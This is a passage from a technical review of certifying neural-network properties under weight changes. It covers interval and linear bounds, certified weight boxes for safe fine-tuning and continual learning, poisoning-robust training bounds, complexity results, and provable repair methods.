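The right-hand side has no product of two unknowns, so the verifier can carry it through the network and cancel matching terms. For the box of half-width 0.2, intervals without a split give an output bound of 2.88. Linear bounds give h1 ≤ 0.4x + 0.8 and h2 ≤ −0.4x + 0.8. The x terms cancel, so the output is at most 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92, which is a third lower than the interval bound but still above 1.5. Linear bounds proved the property for the original weights without splitting, but for the whole box the verifier needs the split at 0.

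Linear bounds aren't always tighter than interval bounds when the weights are uncertain. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) extended CROWN, a standard linear method, to interval weights and found that the order of multiplication matters. Suppose a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 multiplies the sum of 1 and −1. Interval propagation works forwards, so it computes the sum first and gets exactly 0. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it multiplies each number by the weight separately. It treats the two uses of the weight as independent and gets a range of [−0.4, 0.4]. In their tests, CROWN tended to be tighter on deeper networks, while intervals could be tighter on shallow, wide ones, so they compute both and keep the tighter bound for each value.

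### How wide are the certified regions?

Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, measured how far the weights of one layer can move before the network might misclassify a given image. Because the image and the earlier layers are fixed, the values entering the changed layer are known exactly, and the verifier only has to bound the layers after that one. The method uses binary search to find the largest range of weight changes it can certify.

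The table gives results for a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits. For comparison, it includes the largest weight change made by an attack that alters a network's weights to make it misclassify chosen images.

| Layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

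Between layer 10 and layer 7, the certified width falls by a factor of about 4,000, while the weight change the attack uses falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues take the attack results as a sign that earlier layers are more fragile, but they also say that their bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. The attack figures suggest that loose bounds explain most of the drop in certified width, but a better attack might succeed with a much smaller change.

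Weng and colleagues didn't measure fine-tuning distances, so only a rough comparison is possible. In the ACAS Xu experiments described earlier, rounding to 16 bits changed the weights by an average of 0.00009, and retraining changed them by an average of 0.48. The certified width for the digit classifier's last layer is much larger than the average rounding change, but the widths for layers 7 and 8 are too small to cover it. All of these widths are far smaller than the average retraining change. These are different networks, and retraining usually moves weights further than a short round of fine-tuning. But the averages also understate how easily a network can leave the certified box, because a single weight outside its interval is enough.

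The certified widths still helped with quantization. Weng and colleagues used them to limit how far each layer's weights could move during rounding, which raised test accuracy by around 10% on an eight-layer classifier of house numbers. They usually set the limit at the median certified width over 100 training images. The quantized network had no guarantee, because the limit exceeded the certified width for about half of those images and the certificates covered changes to only one layer at a time.

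### Margins and training for flatness

For the last layer, a simple formula is enough to certify a region of weights. Tsai and colleagues show that if each weight in that layer moves by at most ε, the gap between two class scores changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the values entering the layer. If those values add up to 50 and the gap is 3, the class can't change if ε is below 0.03. For earlier layers, their bound uses a product of norms, which *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) calls pessimistic. That paper instead derives a formula for the smallest weight change that can break a prediction.

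Tsai and colleagues also use their bounds to study generalization, or how well performance on the training data carries over to new data. They measure it under the worst weight change in a box and add a penalty to the training loss that favours networks that keep their margins under such changes.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) takes a related approach, using a general tool for computing linear bounds that can treat weights as uncertain in the same way as inputs. During training, the method minimises a proved upper bound on the loss over all weights within a set distance of the current ones. If that bound is close to zero, the loss on the training data is low throughout the region. Test accuracy tended to improve, especially with very large training batches, but the researchers couldn't rule out that this was a side effect of the new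 training objective.

A developer could use such training to prepare a network for later fine-tuning. It makes the loss on particular examples less sensitive to weight changes, but the verifier would still have to check any property that covers a whole input region.

### Safety certificates for Bayesian networks

The method of Wicker and colleagues covers all the inputs and all the weights together. They developed it for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of a single setting. They wanted a lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from this distribution satisfies a property on an entire input region. Their algorithm works as follows:

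- It draws a weight setting at random and builds a box around it, making the box wider for weights with more variance.
- It uses interval or linear bounds to check that every input in the region gives a safe output for every weight setting in the box. If the check succeeds, it keeps the box.
- After many draws, it merges overlapping boxes and adds up their probabilities.

Wider boxes cover more probability but are more likely to fail the check. In a network with a million independent weights, a box that covers 90% of the probability must extend about 5.3 standard deviations in both directions for every weight. The intervals must be this wide because the small chances of each weight falling outside its interval add up.

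Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden neurons. For one property, they certified a probability of at least 97.0% in 117 seconds using interval bounds, and at least 98.7% in 628 seconds using linear bounds. On handwritten digits, they certified a probability above 90% for more than half of 100 images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. But they allowed each pixel to change by only 0.001 in networks with two hidden layers, compared with 0.025 in networks with one hidden layer.

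These probabilities apply to weights drawn at random from the distribution, so 97% doesn't mean that a particular fine-tuned network has a 97% chance of being safe. The boxes are more useful for reuse, because the property is guaranteed to hold if the fine-tuned weights lie inside any box that passed the check.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), bounds the average output of a Bayesian network. It multiplies the worst output in each box by the box's probability and assumes the worst possible output everywhere else. If the class probability is at least 0.8 throughout boxes covering 95% of the probability, the average is at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

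### Bounding where training can end up

Choosing a box in advance is partly guesswork, because the developer doesn't know which weights will move. Sosnin and colleagues instead compute an interval for each weight that contains every value that training could produce. They call this abstract gradient training and use it to study data poisoning, in which an attacker alters some of the training examples.

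Each interval begins as a single point, the weight's starting value. At every training step, the method bounds the gradient over all weights in the current intervals and all the changes the attacker could make to the data. It then updates both ends:

- new lower end = old lower end − learning rate × largest gradient
- new upper end = old upper end − learning rate × smallest gradient

Suppose a weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.2. After one gradient step, the weight lies in the interval [0.98, 1.05]. Each step widens the interval by the learning rate times the width of the gradient's range, so the interval can never shrink, even if real training would converge to almost the same weights whatever the attacker did.

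The method also assumes that the attacker can do the most damage to every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. Useful bounds therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds are particularly loose for classification with many classes. Calculating them typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

Fine-tuning suits this method because the developer can freeze most of the network. Sosnin and colleagues pretrained a classifier of retinal scans without one rare disease, then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing that disease. The proved lower bound on accuracy stayed above the pretrained model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. They also fine-tuned the later layers of a car-steering network on video with difficult lighting. The bound on the steering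 error grew as they allowed more mislabeled frames.

These experiments mostly bound accuracy or error on test data, but a verifier could check an old property against the same intervals. If the property held for every weight setting in those intervals, it would still hold after any fine-tuning run that the calculation covers. The developer would have to fix the training procedure in advance and state how much the data could vary.

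*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses these intervals to bound the average gap between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. If replacing any one training example hardly changes the loss on new examples, the model can't depend much on any single training example, so the gap should be small. For example, if the loss on a new example stays between 0.30 and 0.34 for every weight setting that training could reach after one replacement, a replacement changes that loss by at most 0.04.

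This calculation applies only to the dataset at hand, but the researchers need one that covers other datasets from the same source. They therefore also bound the effect of replacing k examples, for larger values of k, and give the result less weight as k grows. With their default setting, the final correction for 95% confidence multiplies the bound by about 3.9, regardless of dataset size.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on classifiers, the largest of which was a new final layer trained on top of a language model to detect hate speech. Their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound bounds. The bounds again loosened with more layers and more training steps, and limiting the size of each gradient tightened them.

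### Why an exact answer is harder

All these methods can fail to certify a region that is safe. With fixed weights, a complete verifier avoids this by splitting neurons until every case is linear. If the weights are also unknown, the cases still contain products of unknowns after splitting.

Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (September 2026) shows that deciding whether some input and some weight setting in a box together violate a property is ∃ℝ-complete. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is at least as hard as, and probably harder than, any in NP, the class that contains ordinary ReLU verification.

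The result holds even for networks without ReLU, in which every neuron passes on its input unchanged. Ordinary verification of such a network is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The problem also remains ∃ℝ-complete for narrow boxes, even if the permitted weight change shrinks in proportion to any fixed power of the number of weights.

Wurm's proof turns equations of the forms a + b = c and a × b = 1 into a network:

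- The input is always 1, so a neuron that receives it through a weight a has the value a. Each unknown in the equations becomes a neuron in this way.
- An equation a + b = c is a linear condition on three of these neurons.
- For a × b = 1, the network uses an extra weight q in two places. In one, q multiplies the neuron with value a, which gives qa. In the other, q multiplies the input, which gives q.
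- The conditions q = b and qa = 1 then force a × b to equal 1.

A weight setting can meet all the conditions only if the equations have a solution. The input is fixed, so the difficulty arises even at a single input.

The proof depends on using the same weight twice, as convolutional layers do when they apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Wurm leaves open the complexity when each weight appears only once and has its own interval, and when only one weight is uncertain. For counterfactual explanations, *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) had already shown that deciding whether some model in a box invalidates a given suggestion is NP-complete, and used approximate estimates instead.

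Some complete verifiers use mixed-integer programs. Wurm shows that adding the weights to these programs as extra variables cannot keep the encoding reasonably small for every network unless ∃ℝ and NP are the same class. Interval bounds remain sound, but they become looser because they treat the two uses of a shared weight as independent. Wurm's result concerns the worst case, and individual networks can still be easy. In the running example, splitting the input range once gave the exact limit of 0.225.

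Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that adding a little random noise to every weight doesn't make the worst case easy either. No complete verifier can verify the resulting networks in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer, built so that changing a hidden weight or bias moves the output by at most twice the size of the change, whatever the input. The effect of several changes is at most the sum of their individual limits, so if 100 hidden weights each move by 0.001, the output moves by at most 0.2. This bound certifies a whole region of weights for all inputs at once, but it relies on a sensitivity limit that ordinary training doesn't provide.

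## Can fine-tuning be restricted so that a guarantee is kept?

Fine-tuning can keep a guarantee if the developer moves the weights back into a certified region after every training step. The region comes from a proof about the original network, and the guarantee holds for all weights inside it, however long fine-tuning runs and whatever data it uses. The fine-tuned network may perform poorly on the new task, because the region may not contain a network that does it well.

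Projection onto a box replaces any weight outside its interval with the nearest end of that interval. In the running example, the original network is h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), o = h1 + h2, and o must stay at or below 1.5 for x in [−1, 1]. The box certified earlier lets each of the four weights vary by up to 0.2. An earlier update, h1 = ReLU(1.1x), h2 = ReLU(−0.9x), o = 1.6 h1 + 1.2 h2, broke the property with an output of 1.76. Only the output weight of 1.6 lies outside the box. Projection reduces it to 1.2, which lowers the maximum output to 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, so the property holds again.

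### Locally invariant domains

*Provably Safe Model Updates*, by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, turns this idea into a general method. Let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for how badly a network with weights θ does on input x, whose correct answer is y. A connected region T of weight settings is a locally invariant domain if it contains the current weights and

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

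The average is over the inputs and answers of the old task. In the experiments, the score measures error, so δ = 0.1 means accuracy stays at or above 90%.

An update inside the region can therefore still change how the network classifies a particular image. The definition allows other scores, including one that counts an image as a failure if some small change to it alters its predicted class. That score would give a guarantee about the share of images that are locally robust, but the experiments don't test it.

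A region that contains only the current weights satisfies the definition but permits no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can, since enlarging a region can never worsen the best result available inside it. An exact search over all shapes is intractable, so they search over boxes and use interval bounds on the weights to check each box.

### Searching for a large box

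The search maximises the size of the box while keeping the bound on the average score below δ. It combines the two aims in one formula:

size of box + λ × (δ − upper bound on the average score)

λ is a penalty for breaking the limit. The search alternates between adjusting the ends of the intervals to increase this total and adjusting λ. If the box breaks the limit, λ rises until shrinking the box increases the total, and if the box is well within the limit, λ falls and the box grows.

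Suppose all four weights in the running example share the same half-width r, and the limit applies to the worst output instead of an average score. The bound is (1 + r)². At r = 0.3 the bound is 1.69, so λ rises and the box shrinks. At r = 0.1 it is 1.21, so λ falls and the box grows. A well-tuned search ends near the exact answer, r = 0.225.

Gradient steps need a score that changes smoothly. Accuracy jumps whenever the predicted class of an image changes, so during the search Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They then compute a lower bound on true accuracy over the finished box, and this bound is the certificate. This step is essential because the search may stop at a box that slightly breaks the limit.

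The largest box was not the most useful. In one run, the search was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early. The search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output while leaving the important weights almost fixed. The researchers therefore stop the search early, save several boxes along the way and certify each one. During fine-tuning, they project the weights onto the closest box or onto the one that gives the lowest error on the current batch of data.

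If the network learns several tasks in turn, its weights have to stay inside the box for every earlier task. For example, if one task allows a weight to lie in [0.8, 1.2] and another allows [0.9, 1.4], both guarantees hold while it stays in [0.9, 1.2].

### Correcting for a limited sample

The definition concerns average performance on all the data the old task could produce, but the developer has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the safety margin. If the score always lies between a and b, the developer can claim the limit δ with confidence 1 − β as long as

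measured average ≤ δ − (b − a) × √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples. The measured average here is the verifier's upper bound over the whole box.

With 1,000 images and 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.605 / 2000), or about 0.048. To promise 90% accuracy, the developer needs a measured worst-case accuracy of at least 94.8%. With 10,000 images, 91.5% is enough.

The formula assumes that the developer draws the examples independently and does not use them to choose the box. A careful developer would search for the box with one set of data and certify it with another. Saving several boxes also raises the margin slightly. With ten boxes, for all ten guarantees to hold with 99% confidence, each needs 99.9% confidence, which raises the margin for 1,000 images to about 0.059.

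### An earlier method that shrinks the box

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, had already trained networks inside nested boxes. Their method, InterContiNet, handles each new task in two stages:

- It trains the centre of the new box on the new task, keeping it inside the previous box.
- It gives each weight the widest interval that still fits inside the previous one, then shrinks the intervals until the worst accuracy in the box reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy.

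For example, if the previous interval was [0.8, 1.2] and the new centre is 1.1, the new interval can extend at most 0.1 on either side of it.

The network reached 95.3% accuracy on the first of a sequence of clothing-recognition tasks. With the share set to 95%, the method guaranteed that this accuracy would never fall below about 90.5%. With the share set to 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but the actual accuracy stayed above 90%, so a low guaranteed minimum doesn't mean that the network has forgotten the old task.

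The table shows average accuracy after five tasks, each with two classes. Learning without Forgetting, which gives no guarantee, trains the network to keep its old outputs while it learns from new data.

| Data | What the network must answer | Ordinary training | Learning without Forgetting | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Which of two classes, knowing the task | 96.3% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
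| MNIST | One of two labels shared by all tasks | 64.6% | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| MNIST | One of all ten classes | 19.0% | 49.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Which of two classes, knowing the task | 64.7% | 93.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One of two labels shared by all tasks | 69.2% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | One of all ten classes | 15.6% | 13.9% | 19.1% |

InterContiNet forgot less than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 the advantage was sometimes tiny, and Learning without Forgetting did better in four of the six comparisons. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the training data, with no correction for sampling. It also excludes networks with batch normalization, because future data would shift the averages those layers use.

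Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues criticise InterContiNet because it accepts any valid box instead of looking for a large one. In their tests, its boxes often shrank so much that the weights could hardly change. Their own search was also faster. Training on two MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the boxes, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet, including 52 to find the boxes. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

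### Certificates and actual accuracy

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on Split-MNIST, the same kind of five-task sequence. They certified all the weights of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network was told which task an image came from, all the continual learning methods did well, as expected of every method except unrestricted training. When it had to choose among all the digits seen so far, every method's accuracy fell with each new task. The new method's accuracy was competitive, and its certificate guaranteed a minimum accuracy that would hold through any later training.

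"Competitive" is a low standard in that setting, though. In a separate test with only two tasks, the box that protected the first pair of digits left the network with 20% accuracy on the second pair. The researchers raised this to 73% by using a small sample from the second task to decide where the box should be wide. They froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to that task, to focus the search on the rest. Without such a sample, they froze the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task and reached only 39%. Using the sample doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the final certificate still covers every weight setting in the box, but the developer needs to know roughly what the next update is for.

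Keeping some old data also helps, because the developer can use it to certify a new box around the current weights if they reach the edge of their box before the network has learned the new task. In the hardest MNIST setting, this approach with 15,000 stored examples beat A-GEM, which replays old data without a guarantee.

For Split-CIFAR, the researchers trained every layer of a pretrained ResNet18 image network on the first task, then fine-tuned only the last layer on the later tasks. When all tasks shared the same two labels, their method's average accuracy was consistently higher than that of the other methods. The certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, as expected of a worst-case bound. Choosing among all the classes remained very difficult for every method.

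The language experiments also changed only the last layer. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect hate speech in one dataset, using text representations from several language models, such as OpenAI's and Voyage AI's. They certified a box for it and then fine-tuned it inside the box on each of five other datasets. The certificates often guaranteed much of the original accuracy on the first dataset, and actual accuracy stayed above the guaranteed level. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than without the restriction. A similar test, which trained a sentiment classifier on English text and fine-tuned it on other languages, also produced useful certificates.

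In both language tests, some restricted models beat the baseline, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights but gives no guarantee. However, the researchers ran the baseline with only one language model's representations, so a restricted classifier may have done better because it started from better representations.

### Safe actions instead of average accuracy

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same kind of box to protect a stricter property. The network chooses an agent's action in each state, and is fine-tuned for a new task by reinforcement learning. The developer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, moving into a hole is unsafe. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe, and the property requires the agent to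 choose a safe action in every such state.

The agent chooses the action with the highest probability. That choice jumps from one action to another, so the search uses a smooth substitute, the total probability of all the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the agent's choice must be safe:

- The average probability of a safe action is above 1/(1 + M), so the most likely safe action is too.
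- The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so each of them does too.
- The most likely action is therefore a safe one.

For two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. Below it, the total tells us little. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for an unsafe one, the agent chooses safely. With 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total has risen from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent now chooses the unsafe action. Training that merely increased the total could therefore make the agent less safe. (The paper's formal list of properties wrongly treats any total at or below the threshold as proof of an unsafe choice, but its text and examples correct this.)

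The threshold is less restrictive than it looks because the method can divide the network's scores by a small number before turning them into probabilities. This makes the highest-scoring action more probable without changing which action that is, so the total probability of safe actions moves towards 1 in any state where the agent already chooses safely.

In the theorem, M is the largest number of safe actions in any state. If the verifier proves that the total probability of the safe actions exceeds M/(1 + M) in every safety-critical state and for every weight setting in the box, then every network in the box acts safely in all those states. Projecting the weights back into the box after each training step therefore preserves the guarantee throughout fine-tuning. The guarantee needs no correction for sampling, because the verifier checks every safety-critical state.

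The table gives averages over ten training runs on a 4×4 Frozen Lake grid. The new task moves the holes.

| Training | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe attempts at the old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
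| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Unrestricted fine-tuning kept 88% of the critical states safe, but only 10% of attempts at the old task ended without a fall, because one bad choice along the path is enough to cause one. The guarantee also does not ensure that the agent reaches the goal. In one run out of ten, the SafeAdapt agent avoided every hole but no longer reached the goal, as the reward column shows.

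On another set of layouts, with grids up to 8×8, unrestricted fine-tuning kept only about half of the critical states safe, and elastic weight consolidation kept 67% to 79% safe. SafeAdapt again kept all of them safe, but its average reward on the new task fell to 0.88 on the largest grid. The other two methods, which offer no proof of safety, still scored 1.00 there.

### What the box costs

The SafeAdapt proof works because a small grid has few enough states to list. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, and Anisimov and colleagues leave that case to future work. The guarantee also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action, and the safety rule looks only one step ahead.

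Interval bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, so an interval in an early layer uses up much more of the permitted error than an equally wide interval near the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in deep networks the search may therefore leave the early layers almost frozen. Because the bounds loosen this way, certifying only the last layer of a large model is practical, but it works only if the frozen layers already extract what the new task needs.

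Fine-tuning within a certified box can be too restricted even for a shallow network. Suppose the new task in the running example requires an output of 3 at x = 2, an input outside the protected range. Within the box, the output at x = 2 is at most 1.2 × 1.2 × 2 = 2.88, so fine-tuning can't reach 3. Yet raising the weight into h1 to 1.5 would give an output of 3 at x = 2 and exactly 1.5 at x = 1, which satisfies both the new task and the old property. The box excludes this network because the old property must hold even if every weight rises to its limit at once.

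### Updates planned in advance

A certified box is most useful to someone who has to show that an update is safe before making it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give medical devices as an example. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the Canadian and British regulators, published guiding principles on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use machine learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say the FDA's guidelines allow pre-planned model updates only if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

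A box could supply part of that evidence. A manufacturer could certify that a diagnostic classifier keeps at least a stated accuracy on the original patient group for any weights in the box, then update the classifier within the box as data arrive from new hospitals. The certificate would not cover accuracy at the new hospitals, which the manufacturer would still have to test. It would also become less relevant if the original patient group changed.

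Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also suggest that the publisher of a language model could let customers fine-tune it inside a box that preserves its safety training. Unlike the defences discussed earlier, which are unproved, this would guarantee a minimum score on a defined safety test. A company could enforce the limits if it ran the fine-tuning itself, but not if users downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them on their own. Anyone with the new weights and the published box could still quickly check whether the weights were inside it.

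### Repairs that change only part of the network's behaviour

When the update only has to correct a known mistake, the developer can try to change as little as possible. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, does this with the separate activation and value weights described earlier. Since the output varies linearly with edits to one layer of value weights, the requirements form a linear program. A solver can then find the smallest edit that satisfies them or prove that no edit to that layer can satisfy them.

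In the update whose output reached 1.76 at x = 1, h1 = ReLU(1.1x) and the output weight on h1 is 1.6. If the repair changes the value weight into h1 by Δ, the output at x = 1 becomes 1.6 × (1.1 + Δ). This is at most 1.5 if Δ is −0.1625 or lower, so the smallest repair lowers the weight to 0.9375. The output is a straight line between x = 0 and x = 1, and the repair can't change where that line starts and ends along x. Checking the two ends therefore proves the property for every x between them.

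The same reasoning lets the method repair infinitely many inputs at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier whose accuracy drops from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. A repair along the line from a clear image to its foggy version covers every amount of fog in between. The method has to find every linear piece of the network along that line, which is fast even in large networks. It can handle two-dimensional sets of inputs only in medium-sized networks, so it would not suit a property in which every pixel can vary.

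Sotoudeh and Thakur aim to leave dissimilar inputs alone, which they call "locality", but they guarantee the smallest change to the weights instead. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, object that changing even one weight can alter the output for inputs far from the mistake. They also point out that using separate weights for activation and value can make the output jump where a neuron switches on or off.

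Their own tool, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small patch network. It works on one linear piece at a time:

- It finds the piece that contains the faulty input, which is the set of inputs that activate the same neurons.
- It finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output correct on the whole piece.
- It builds a support function g(x) that equals 1 on the piece and falls quickly to 0 outside it.
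- It adds ReLU(p + g − 1) − ReLU(−p + g − 1) to the original output.

On the faulty piece, g is 1 and the added term equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLU terms are zero as long as p is between −1 and 1. For the faulty update above, setting p(x) = −0.26x lowers the output from 1.76x to 1.5x for x in [0, 1] and leaves it unchanged for negative x.

In this tiny network, editing the weight into h1 also affects only positive x. A neuron in a larger network is active on many linear pieces, so editing its weights affects all of them, but a patch still affects only one piece and a thin margin around it. Of these methods, patching is the most like a small edit in a program. An old guarantee still holds, and doesn't need to be verified again, if its input region doesn't touch the patched area. For the ACAS Xu network that failed the eighth property, a developer would need to check only whether the patches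 overlap the regions of the third and fourth properties.

Each patch repairs only one linear piece, so correcting a widespread fault could take many patches. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that REASSURE significantly reduced performance inside the repaired pieces. The competing method changes the network less there, but its basic guarantee covers only the repaired samples, not the inputs around them. Local repair also can't replace ordinary fine-tuning, because a developer teaching a network a new task usually has no short list of mistakes to patch.

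### Guarantees built into the architecture

Some networks satisfy a property whatever their weights are, so fine-tuning can't break it. In the running example, the developer could add a fixed last step that replaces the output o with 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − o). This leaves any o up to 1.5 unchanged and lowers any higher output to 1.5. The property then needs no new proof after an update, as long as fine-tuning doesn't change this step.

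Such a cap can hide a problem, because the network underneath may have lost its safe behavior and now depend on the cap. Anisimov and colleagues make this criticism of shields, which override an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. A cap also needs a rule that someone can write down. Nobody can write one that gives the correct class for every photograph, so a cap won't guarantee that an image classifier is right.

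Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, build a less obvious property into a layer. The layer models consumers that compete for a fixed amount M of some resource, such as molecules that bind to a limited supply of a protein. It finds the free amount f that satisfies

M = f + Σ xⱼ f / (Kⱼ + f)

Here xⱼ is the amount of consumer j, and Kⱼ is a learned number that is lower for consumers that bind more tightly. The fraction f / (Kⱼ + f) is the share of consumer j that is bound.

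Adding more of one competitor always lowers the bound share of the others. The right-hand side grows with f for any positive values of the Kⱼ. A new competitor adds to that side, so f must fall to keep the two sides equal, and every bound share falls with it. For example, if M = 2 and one consumer has x = 1 and K = 1, then f is √2 and the consumer's bound share is about 0.59. If an identical competitor joins, f drops to 1 and the share to 0.5.

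The argument relies only on each K being positive, which the layer ensures by passing its learned numbers through a function with positive outputs. Khodagholi and colleagues therefore state, as a proposition, that the property holds at every step of any training run, with any data, loss or optimiser. They trained the layer on measurements of gene silencing, and it predicted about as accurately as an ordinary network of the same size, though neither predicted well.

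The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect. It doesn't limit how far a share can fall or ensure that the prediction is accurate. It also depends on the consumers competing. In some mixtures of chemicals, adding one substance makes a surface absorb more of another, and a layer with the guarantee built in could never learn this effect.
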